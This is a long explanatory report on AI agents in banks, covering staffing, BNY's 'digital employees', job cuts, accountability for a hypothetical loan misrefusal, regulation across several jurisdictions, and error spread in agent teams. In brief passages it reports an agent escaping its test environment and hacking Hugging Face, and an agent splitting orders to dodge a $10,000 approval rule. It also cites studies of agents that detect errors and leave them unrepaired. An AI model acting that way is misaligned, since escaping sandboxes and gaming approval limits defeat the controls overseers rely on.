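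Analysts no longer do the collecting, the copying or most of the writing. Writing instructions and watching for drift become separate jobs. Staff still make the decisions, but they no longer gather the evidence themselves.

McKinsey recommends keeping manual work for the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15% to 20% of cases. At 15% to 20%, analysts would handle 12 to 16 of the 80 daily files. If each of these harder files takes half a day, the team needs six to eight analysts. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the other files, that adds about 16 or 17 hours a day, or three people. With an instruction writer, a tester and the agent owner, the team would have 12 to 14 members, down from 24.

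These are assumptions, and a bank that reviewed only a sample of the routine files would need fewer people. But they make it hard to believe McKinsey's chart of "raw productivity potential", in which a practitioner who supervises a factory of agents produces 20 times as much as one who works by hand. If 15% of files still take a person as long as an average file did before, output per person cannot exceed about 6.7 times its earlier level, even if the other files take no human time. A 20-fold gain would require exceptions to fall to 5% of files, or agents to do most of the work on the exceptions too.

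The bank will also have to change how it judges its analysts. They used to complete four files a day and now complete two, so they would appear to be underperforming under the old target. McKinsey recommends adjusting targets and warns that getting staff to adopt a new system typically takes about twice as long as building it.

### Digital workers with human managers

BNY has gone furthest in treating agents as staff. In July 2025, Finextra reported that the bank had dozens of "digital employees" with their own logins and direct managers. Some cleaned up code and others validated payment instructions. By October there were more than 100, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) gives 134 in February 2026, alongside about 48,100 people. The Daily Upside's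 *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices* reports that a BNY executive put the figure at 160 in March, but PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) gives roughly 140 in April. Either the bank retired some of them within weeks or its executives count differently.

Each digital employee at BNY has an entry in the staff directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Robin Vince, has described one, nicknamed Payment Pete, whose human manager is responsible for its training, quality control and something like an appraisal. The bank is also developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether to assign work to an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. It includes scorecards for the digital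 employees and a procedure for retiring them when a better version arrives.

Comparing agents with staff is useful for managing access, because the bank can revoke an agent's login as it would a person's, but less useful for judging performance, because an edit to an agent's instructions can make its good record meaningless. The Financial Stability Board has also abandoned its "synthetic employees" suggestion.

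Microsoft reports that checks which took a person five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds with the payments agent, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Neither figure includes the time people spend reviewing the agent's corrections, and Microsoft, as a supplier, has a reason to choose flattering figures.

KPMG advises other banks on how to divide work between staff and agents, classing each role as hybrid, agent-only or human-only, El Economista reports. In KPMG's June 2026 survey, 51% of banks were testing agents, so for many of them hybrid teams are still a plan.

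### How many agents can one person supervise?

Published ratios run from two or three agents per person to more than 20. Part of the spread comes from what each source counted.

| Source | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 15 to 20 agents per person in a chart, "20 or more" in the text | Its own consulting experience with financial-crime work, no bank named |
| American Banker | 200 agents and 30 people under one manager | A hypothetical case, in which the manager used to lead 300 people |
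| Clark | Two or three agents at once | One adviser's own experience, outside banking |
| Microsoft | Several digital employees and thousands of people under one manager | The executive who leads AI enablement in BNY's operations |
| InvestmentNews | One digital employee to about 359 people | 134 digital employees divided into BNY's whole workforce |

None of these figures is a count of supervisors at a retail bank. BNY's bank-wide figure is very small partly because each digital employee is a "super agent" built from several agents, and because it excludes the small agents that staff make for themselves. PYMNTS reports that more than half of BNY's employees are building agents into their own workflows.

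McKinsey's ratio also depends on how engineers divide up the work. The ten squads in its KYC case contain 40 to 50 agents, so at 15 to 20 agents per supervisor, two or three supervisors would be enough. If the engineers merged each squad into a single agent, the ratio would give less than one supervisor for the same number of files. A bank that plans its staffing from such a ratio could cut its reviewers by regrouping its agents. The number of cases that reach a person and the time each one takes are a sounder basis for staffing.

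Attention also limits how many agents one person can supervise. Brian Elliott, the adviser in Clark's column, had heard people say that engineers should run ten agents at once, which he considers a massive cognitive load. Researchers call the resulting overload "AI brain fry". Elliott's concern applies to someone who directs agents through varied work, and a supervisor whose agents all do the same KYC check could probably manage more.

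Managers may be responsible for more work. Senior leaders in many banks have six to nine direct reports, according to Oliver Wyman's *Will AI run the bank of the future?*. The consultancy expects them to take on broader responsibilities without extra layers of management, because agents will do much of the coordination. It does not name a bank that has already made this change.

Wider spans also complicate managers' pay, since many firms grade managers by the number of people under them. The human resources specialists Clark spoke to agreed that existing managers would not have their pay cut for replacing half their staff with several dozen agents, which removes one reason for them to resist the replacement.

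### Jobs cut, moved and outsourced

Barclays announced the clearest recent cuts at a large retail bank on 22 October 2026, when it said it would remove about 5,000 jobs worldwide by the end of the year, around 5% of its workforce. It had already removed 1,000. About 60% of the cuts are in support functions, including software developers. According to IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026), call-centre volumes fell by 10% over the past year, which the bank attributes to better technology for customers, and the number of employees per branch fell by about as much.

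The announcement does not make clear how many of these jobs AI replaced. Barclays' chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, described AI as the icing on the cake and years of investment in systems as the cake. The £1.1 billion of gross savings that the bank expects in 2027 also includes savings from simpler processes and organisation. Barclays did not say how many of the affected employees might get other roles. According to KBC's *Barclays cutting 5,000 jobs as it increases reliance on AI*, a significant share of the cuts is expected to fall in India, where staff do back-office work for the bank. The Unite union accused Barclays of using AI as an excuse to discard loyal staff, and argued that employers should improve people's skills so that they can stay.

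National Australia Bank (NAB) announced in the same month that it would cut up to 2,500 of its more than 40,000 staff by mid-2027, including up to 1,500 by the end of 2026, citing "rapid technological change" among its reasons. According to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'*, the Finance Sector Union said that executives refused to confirm whether AI was behind the cuts, and that the bank would move about 180 roles to Vietnam and India. NAB promises redeployment and retraining opportunities as well as redundancy pay, but the article gives no figure for how many people the bank expects to redeploy. The union also said staff were already stressed by the workloads left by earlier cuts. If so, the remaining staff have little spare time to supervise agents.

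HSBC, Standard Chartered and Danske Bank have also flagged AI-related job cuts in 2026, KBC reports. Standard Chartered's plan, announced in May, covers more than 7,000 corporate-function roles. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employers across all US industries had cited AI in 21% of the job cuts announced in 2026 as of September. This figure relies on the reasons employers gave, so it may be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales, or too low, because some employers, like NAB, avoid the subject.

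JPMorganChase shows how a bank can shrink its operations staff without announcing a large round of cuts. In 2025 it forecast that the number of operations employees in its consumer bank would fall by 10% over five years while the business grew by at least 25%, according to Quartr's *JPMorganChase (JPM) Investor Day 2025 summary*. Each employee would then handle about 39% more business, a gain of nearly 7% a year. The bank seems to be roughly on schedule. In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), its chief financial officer reported that accounts per operations employee had risen 6% in a year and that client-facing roles had grown while operations and support had shrunk. The officer credited a broad range of efficiency measures, not agents in particular.

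Citizens, the Rhode Island bank that uses agents to sort complaints, has so far cut its use of outside suppliers in contact centres and software engineering instead of laying off its own staff, American Banker reports. Its own employees' jobs are safer as a result, but the suppliers' call handlers may lose theirs, and those losses would not appear in Citizens' headcount. NAB also intends to reduce its use of consultants and contractors. Comparisons of banks' job numbers before and after agents need to include outsourced staff, because otherwise a bank that outsourced heavily will appear to have automated without job losses.

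There is a milder dispute about BNY. Vince said in October 2025 that the bank did not see headcount changes as the consequence of adopting AI, Axios reported. Four months later, Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital employees, AI bootcamps*, noted that people had done some of the digital employees' jobs a year earlier. Both can be true if the bank moved those people to other work. BNY still hires thousands of people a year, but it is preparing for a workforce shaped like a diamond instead of a pyramid, with fewer people at the bottom.

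### Is the remaining work better?

Banks and their suppliers usually promise that agents will free staff for higher-value work. The best evidence for this comes from BNY, where some payments staff who used to repair faulty instructions now look for patterns in bad data, compare clients on data quality and help design and test AI tools. Most people would prefer this work to repairing faulty instructions. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the repair staff made this move, what the others do now, or whether anyone's pay changed.

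Peter Piatetsky, whose company Castellum.AI sells agents for sanctions and money-laundering checks, told American Banker that in a scenario where a bank grows without hiring many more compliance officers, "all the humans get promoted". But agents do the research and first drafts that used to occupy junior analysts, so even if every current employee moves up, fewer people get the entry-level jobs where analysts have traditionally learned the work.

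In the hypothetical KYC team, the six to eight analysts on exceptions have more interesting jobs than before, and the instruction writer and the tester probably do too. The three reviewers spend their days reading files that are nearly always fine. The remaining 10 to 12 people have left the team. Whether agents have improved work there depends on whom you ask, and a survey of current staff would miss those who left.

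Reviewing can be duller than casework, which requires the analyst to find something out. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about glazed-eyed workers who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. In Clark's column, Elliott complains instead that agents demand too much attention. A bank could have both problems, with some staff bored by approving one long queue and others overloaded by managing several agents.

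Agents can also watch staff more closely than a supervisor could. If Citizens adopts the call-checking agents it is piloting, call handlers will be checked constantly instead of occasionally. That could be fairer, since a supervisor's sample may include someone's worst call of the month. It could also be oppressive if the bank uses the software's tone scores to rank people. One of Chabria's client banks is considering agents for "four eyes" checks, in which a second person normally approves a payment or a sanctions decision. Those agents would give human workers feedback on their finished tasks.

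Some jobs around agents are growing. Advertisements for banking jobs that involve "responsible AI" rose by almost 660% in a year, according to the hiring data firm Draup, which Clark cites. Without the starting number, we can't tell whether that means a few hundred jobs or many thousands, and a laid-off call handler is unlikely to get one without long retraining. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026) reported that bank staff were uneasy.

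The new checking jobs may not last either. In *Banking and AI*, a McKinsey partner lists "doers, checkers, hands-on coders" as roles that will go away entirely, and expects people to supervise agents closely at first and much less later. Oversight is also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, against 20% to 25% for the AI model's usage fees. A bank that has already replaced its call handlers and wants to save more will look next at the people who check the agents.

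## Who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake?

The bank is accountable for its AI agents' mistakes because regulators cannot fine an agent and customers cannot sue one. In some countries, individual managers are accountable too. Within the bank, several groups of people share responsibility, and an outside supplier often holds part of the evidence. How well these groups and the supplier can account for a mistake depends mostly on records they made before it happened.

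### A refused loan

Six months after opening her account, Maria Kowalczyk asks the bank for a £5,000 loan. One agent reads her monthly pay from a photographed payslip, another works out whether she can afford the repayments, and a third writes to her with the result. The payslip shows £2,840, but the first agent records £840. Based on that figure, the second agent rightly concludes that she can't afford the loan, and four minutes later she receives a letter telling her her income is too low.

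Real tools make such errors. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon) describes a Financial Stability Board case study in which a midsize bank used generative AI to draft the written case for a loan. Drafting time fell from over a day to 15 minutes, but the tool extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy, so staff had to correct roughly one figure in five. The tool that reads payslips at Kowalczyk's bank is far more accurate and gets about one in 200 wrong.

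The bank's risk staff knew about that error rate and accepted it on condition that a lending officer checked every refusal. In March the head of lending dropped the check because it delayed letters by two days, and didn't tell the risk staff. Then, a week before Kowalczyk applied, the supplier of the document reader's model released an update that made it worse at reading photographs.

Kowalczyk complains, so the bank finds out about the mistake. Many people in her position would borrow elsewhere, and the bank's figures would never show that it had refused them in error. Loans granted in error do show up eventually, as missed payments.

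### What each person must be able to show

The agent owner, here the manager of lending operations, has to reconstruct the case from the photograph, the figure the reader extracted, the model version and the instructions in force that day. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests recording an agent's key intermediate steps, including the tools it used and its reasoning at each decision, and keeping old versions of its instructions so the bank can go back to them. The record of tools and inputs is stronger evidence than the model's written reasons, which may not be what produced its answer. If the bank deleted this material at the end of each session, as Ryt AI does, the owner could show only that there had been a refusal.

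The owner also has to find everyone else the update affected. For lending, the bank could compare the income on each refused application with the salary paid into the applicant's current account. The bank could have run the same comparison before refusing Kowalczyk, which will make the error harder to excuse.

The head of lending must explain why the agents were allowed to refuse loans on their own. The Board's draft lists what a bank can document about each use of AI, including its approved and prohibited applications, known limitations, test results and the people accountable for it. Some large banks keep this information in a central inventory and add each agent's identifier, tools and guardrails. Others, with less AI to track, use spreadsheets. In the more mature banks, staff "certify" an agent within defined limits and record those limits in the inventory. At Kowalczyk's bank, the recorded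 limits would allow the agents to refuse loans only with an officer's check, and the head of lending ran them without it.

Independent risk staff need evidence that they challenged the plan and that the challenge had consequences. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank that tested a new machine-learning model for trading, found that it did not consistently beat the existing model and was harder to evaluate, and postponed it. Although this happened in trading rather than lending, it is the kind of record a risk team wants because the objection changed what the bank did. Kowalczyk's risk team can show a good test and a sensible condition, but not that anyone was checking whether the condition still held.

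Internal auditors have to show that they chose sensibly what to examine, worked independently of the people who built and ran the agents, and followed up what they found. They aren't accountable for the misread payslip itself. If they last sampled refused loans in January, when officers were checking every one, their report would have been correct then but out of date by April.

The head of lending reports to an executive whom the regulator has approved to run retail banking. That executive must be able to show what information they received, what questions they asked and what changed as a result. If the monthly report for March showed that refusal letters were going out two days faster, an executive who asked why would have learned about the missing check. More than one executive may have to answer, since another probably oversees suppliers and a third heads risk. The law firm Addleshaw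 Goddard expects that widespread use of AI could trigger the legal duties of many senior managers at once.

The board sets the limits on how much risk the bank will take. The June draft suggests these limits could include outright bans, for example on fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Directors should be able to produce the limits they set and the reports they used to check that the bank stayed within them. Those reports need to cover failures as well as savings, because a board that saw only the time saved would have taken the removal of the check as good news.

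The supplier's duties depend largely on its contract with the bank. The FCA, which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to notice of model changes, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). With that right, the agent owner could have retested the reader before the update went live. The Financial Stability Board's draft also mentions warranties and indemnities, under which a supplier makes promises about its product and compensates the bank if they prove false. Whatever the contract says, Kowalczyk's complaint is against the bank, which remains accountable even for a model whose training data it has never seen. Freas and colleagues list this "accountability gap" among the recurring problems that banks report with outside AI.

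Suppose the check had still been running, and a tired officer had clicked "approve" on the refusal. The head of lending and the agent owner would still be responsible for how many refusals the officer had to check per hour and whether the screen showed the payslip. The bank would miss those decisions if it gave in to the temptation to blame the officer and close the inquiry.

This evidence is hard to put together. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* points out that in most firms, the technology, operations, compliance and risk departments each have part of the information about an AI system. At Kowalczyk's bank, the risk staff knew the error rate, the lending department knew about the dropped check, and the supplier knew about the update. Any two of these facts together should have raised concern.

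### What binds and what advises

Most of what regulators have published about AI agents is advice. The binding rules are mostly older and apply whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

| Where | Binding | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Senior Managers and Certification Regime; Consumer Duty | Mills Review; FCA papers of 19 October and 24 November 2026 |
| Singapore | General financial law | Guidelines on AI risk management, issued 7 October 2026 |
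| European Union | Data protection law on automated decisions; AI Act duties for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Data protection authorities' guidelines |
| United States | Duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Model-risk guidance |
| International | None | Financial Stability Board's 12 practices |

### United Kingdom

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators approve the people in the most senior jobs, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the bank itself must certify each year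 that they are fit for their jobs.

The regime doesn't assign AI to a particular manager. Addleshaw Goddard counts this among the most acute uncertainties for UK firms, which have to decide for themselves who is personally accountable. A bank could make a chief AI officer accountable for all its agents, or make each agent the responsibility of the executive whose department uses it. The second arrangement seems better for a case like Kowalczyk's, because the executive in charge of lending can reinstate the check, while a chief AI officer may only be able to ask for it. Mondaq reports that the FCA calls it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas.

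One of the regime's conduct rules requires senior managers to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee how that person does the work. An agent is not a person, so on a natural reading, an executive who lets agents decide on loans has delegated nothing to them and keeps all the responsibility that the agent owner and other staff have not taken on.

The Consumer Duty binds the bank itself. Since 2023, it has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. Kowalczyk's bank can hardly argue that the refusal was unforeseeable, because the risk staff had measured the error rate and written down the safeguard it required.

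In July 2026 Mills concluded that this framework remains fit for purpose, and made seven priority recommendations to the FCA's board. Both regimes stay as they are, although A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). The FCA has since taken six of the seven recommendations into its current work, focusing on testing, assurance, monitoring and surveillance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It declined to create a new public service to help people with their finances through AI. It is also not asking for more powers, and its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of its existing ones, Legal 500 reports.

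The FCA's paper of 19 October collects examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the examples create no new requirements. Several could describe Kowalczyk's bank. Some firms launched AI tools before deciding who governed them, which left no clear way to escalate risks or challenge decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their audit records. Some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports. In one example of good practice, a firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch. Such a panel would have approved the loan agents with their check in place, but it would have caught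 the later change only if the head of lending had been required to bring that change back to the panel.

The October paper also has reservations about human review as a safeguard. Relying on it too heavily can give firms false comfort while faults in the model or its governance go unrepaired, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Mondaq adds that if people keep having to step in, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it. At Kowalczyk's bank, this would mean asking why an automatic refusal relied on a reader that gets one payslip in 200 wrong.

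A speech on the same day announced that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If an officer had caught the £840 error before the letter went out, it would have been a near-miss, and the bank might one day have to report a pattern of such cases. Near-misses are useful evidence, but a bank that has to report them may find reasons to classify them as something else.

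The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) deals specifically with agents. Senior managers responsible for AI in an area of the business must take "reasonable steps" to understand its risks, provide effective oversight and ensure that escalation arrangements match those risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the bank built the system or bought it, and firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Much of the rest of the paper concerns agents that customers use to deal with their bank.

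The paper is guidance, but firms shouldn't ignore it, because it interprets existing rules that the FCA can enforce through penalties, public censure, bans on individuals doing regulated work, and prosecution.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a global regulation tracker, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the parts on AI life cycle controls and capabilities take effect on 7 October 2028.

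This is slower than MAS first planned. Its November 2025 draft proposed a 12-month transition for everything, according to the law firm Linklaters. The final timetable gives banks an extra year for the controls closest to the agents. It makes sense to put boards and risk systems in order first, but two years is a long time for a technology whose behaviour can change with a supplier's update.

MAS's announcement of its draft AI guidelines, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), calls them "supervisory expectations". MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. In Singapore, Kowalczyk's refusal would mainly be evidence of how well the bank is run.

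### European Union

If Kowalczyk lived in Frankfurt, two European laws would matter. The AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

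Both articles will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them until then. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, so removing the officer's check would not in itself be a breach. The bank would have to show that someone with the authority to intervene was overseeing the agents by other means, but nobody at Kowalczyk's bank was doing this.

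Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the customer's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give their side of the case, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

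Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so banks can try to escape it by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it.

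A bank officer who almost always follows the agents' recommendation is in a similar position, but the ruling doesn't quite settle that case because it concerned a score that one company passed to another. Guidelines from European data protection authorities go further. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank that relies on its officers' involvement to keep decisions outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence that they sometimes disagree with the agents, and that they look at more than the agents' summary when they do.

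### United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give a lender 30 days to notify a consumer whose complete application it turns down. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. These binding rules make no exception for lenders whose models are hard to explain.

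Kowalczyk's letter would probably pass, because "Your income is too low" is specific and was the real reason. It would also help her more than a vague refusal, since she knows what she earns and can see that something is wrong. But the letter doesn't mention the £840, so she can't tell whether the bank misread her payslip or expects borrowers to earn more than £2,840. The bank could include the figure at no cost, and every refused applicant could then check what the agents had read.

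For 15 years, the standard American guidance on a bank's internal controls was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are independent, skilled and influential enough to get a model changed. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance would still cover a conventional scoring model that an agent consults, but not the agent that reads the payslip and feeds the model. An American bank could validate the scoring model thoroughly and still refuse Kowalczyk because of the £840.

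### How the Financial Stability Board changed its text

The Financial Stability Board describes its 12 voluntary practices as a menu and says that banks following them must still comply with local law. But Freas and colleagues expect the practices to influence supervisors, so the changes between the draft of 10 June 2026 and the final text of 15 October matter.

The draft's steps for overseeing agents included naming actions that require human approval and treating agents as "synthetic employees". The final text drops the second step and strengthens the first, with approval triggers and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. According to CNA, the Board attributed the stronger recommendations to feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve. CNA also lists several incidents that had alarmed policymakers, including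 one in July in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and then hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Dropping the phrase mattered for accountability. An employee owes the bank duties, can refuse an improper instruction, can report a colleague and can lose their job. Calling an agent an employee suggests that it shares responsibility, when responsibility falls on the people on either side of it in the chain. BNY's practice of giving agents logins and human managers avoids this problem because a named person answers for each agent's work.

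The replacement wording, that agents don't reason like humans, also affects what managers have to write down. A clerk who read £840 on a payslip might have wondered how Kowalczyk paid £1,100 a month in rent, and asked her without an instruction in the manual. For an agent, somebody has to write that check down, for example as a trigger that sends the case to an officer when the income on the payslip doesn't match the salary in the customer's account. If the trigger is missing, the bank can't blame the agent for lacking common sense.

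### Can a manager answer for a system nobody can fully follow?

A senior manager might object that these duties are impossible to meet, because taking reasonable steps to prevent an error requires some idea of how it could occur. Language models are opaque even to the companies that train them, and several agents together can produce results that nobody designed. The Financial Stability Board concedes in its draft that people can't practicably monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows, and that agents may stray from the bank's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in. On this view, regulators will either punish managers for bad luck or accept paperwork as proof of care. Tamara Raoufi of the law firm TLT says that as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them, "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer and more important to get right.

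The regulators reply that senior managers were never required to follow every decision. According to Mondaq, the FCA expects them to understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area, but not to be experts in its technical detail. Firms have to demonstrate that they understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have, the risks they create" and the necessary controls, according to the November paper quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. A manager can know all of this without knowing why a model turned £2,840 into £840.

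When managers can't fully understand how a system works, the regulators expect them to limit what it does. The Board's draft suggests choosing a more explainable system, adding compensating controls such as closer human oversight, or confining the system to lower-risk work until concerns ease. If a bank can't get enough information from a supplier and no control brings the risk within the bank's limits, the draft says the bank may decide not to use the product.

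An older British case that did not involve AI suggests how this works in practice. In 2018 TSB, a UK retail bank, moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, and many customers then lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. Nobody could expect one executive to follow every part of a new banking platform, but its complexity would not have excused his failure to take those steps.

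The regulators' reply also holds up well in the case of Kowalczyk's loan. Although the misreading was opaque, an executive could have discovered the dropped check, the unreported change and the missing notice from the supplier by asking about each in plain English. Many agent failures will probably combine an inexplicable error with a fully explainable gap in the controls.

Steps that are reasonable for supervising clerks, such as an annual appraisal and an occasional sample of files, are too few for agents. Clerks make different mistakes from one another, so one clerk's bad day does limited damage, and colleagues tend to notice. An agent that reads documents makes the same mistake on every similar payslip until someone stops it. Managers sometimes argue that they never followed every clerk's reasoning either, but this difference weakens the comparison.

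The objection still holds in a rarer kind of case, where the check was running, the supplier gave notice and every agent passed the agent owner's retest, but an error arose only from the way two agents worked together on an unusual file. The executive has probably done what a reasonable person in the job would do, so the regulator would have little reason to act against them personally. The bank would still have to put things right for the customer. UK law already accepts that outcome when a careful manager's staff make an honest mistake, and it seems fair here too.

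Regulators have not settled how much testing is enough for a manager to rely on. Addleshaw Goddard notes that parts of the UK regime remain untested for generative AI, and that the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, SS1/23, predates the technology's widespread use and does not explicitly address all its risks. Until the FCA clarifies the point or brings a case, a cautious executive will want to be able to show a dated record of what the agents were allowed to do, who last tested them together, and what happened the last time someone asked for them to be stopped.

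## How do errors arise and spread in a team of agents?

A team of agents can get a case wrong even when each agent does its own task well. Suppose Maria Kowalczyk's passport had expired two months before she applied for her account. The document reader copies the expiry date correctly, and the identity checker correctly matches her selfie with the portrait. The case writer sees a passport and a successful match, and writes that the bank has verified her identity. The quality checker compares this summary with the file, finds no contradiction and passes it. The error gets through because no agent was assigned to compare the expiry date with today's date.

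Testing each agent alone would not have revealed the gap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It analyses teams whose agents all belong to one organisation, as a bank's own agents do.

### How one agent's error becomes the team's

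In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime and a logistics agent reserves trucks. Each of these later agents acts correctly on the number it received. Agents typically accept what another agent passes them, even a tenfold jump in demand.

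Errors can also spread when an agent doesn't pass on its uncertainty. Kowalczyk's blurred surname had a low confidence score, but if the document reader passes on only the name, every later agent treats it as certain. To prevent this, the bank has to make the document reader pass on the score too.

Agents can also interpret the same word differently. In another of the Gradient Institute's examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent tells the public that the power is back, and the surge in demand causes another blackout. Similarly, a bank's screener might describe a customer as "cleared" because they are on no sanctions list, and the case writer might take this to mean they have passed every financial-crime check.

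An unclear division of tasks can leave gaps, as with the passport date, or put agents in conflict. The Institute imagines a retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in them. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A bank could create a similar conflict by giving one agent a target for settling disputes quickly and another a target for limiting refunds.

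*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual reference on failures in actual runs. It used six expert annotators to study seven popular frameworks for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks. It sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. The tasks were not banking tasks and the models are now old, so its failure frequencies are weak evidence about today's agents.

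The types of failure have held up better. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams where each agent holds information that the others can't see, and matches them to that list. Its types include "filing on unchecked corroboration", where an agent submits a result because something seems to confirm it, and "detection without consequence", where an agent notices a problem and nothing changes. Agents often notice errors without fixing them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line computer tasks. The agents checked their own work more than 99% of the time, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it in only 49% of cases.

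How far errors spread also depends on how the bank arranges the agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and their answers were combined without being checked, and 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked them first. Compared with a single agent, the best teams did 81% better on financial analysis that splits into separate parts, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Account opening involves both kinds of work, so a bank would be wise to try one agent on the whole job before it builds a team.

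### Five steps at 98%

Suppose an application passes through five steps, each handled by an agent that gets it right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step repairs an earlier one, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. About 96 of every 1,000 applications would therefore end up wrong, even though each agent would look excellent in a test. With ten steps, about 183 would.

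An independent checker that catches 70% of the wrong results would catch 67 of the 96 and miss 29, leaving about 2.9% of all results wrong. To match that without a checker, the bank would have to raise the accuracy of every step from 98% to 99.4%.

Errors are rarely fully independent. If the five agents tend to fail on the same applications, such as those with bad photographs, there are fewer than 96 wrong results because several errors fall in one file. But if the checker tends to fail where the agents fail, more errors get through. Suppose half of the 96 wrong results contain mistakes that the checker would make too, so it catches none of them. It still catches 70% of the other 48, or about 34. That leaves 62 wrong results, or 6.2% of all results, so the checker has caught only 35% of the original 96.

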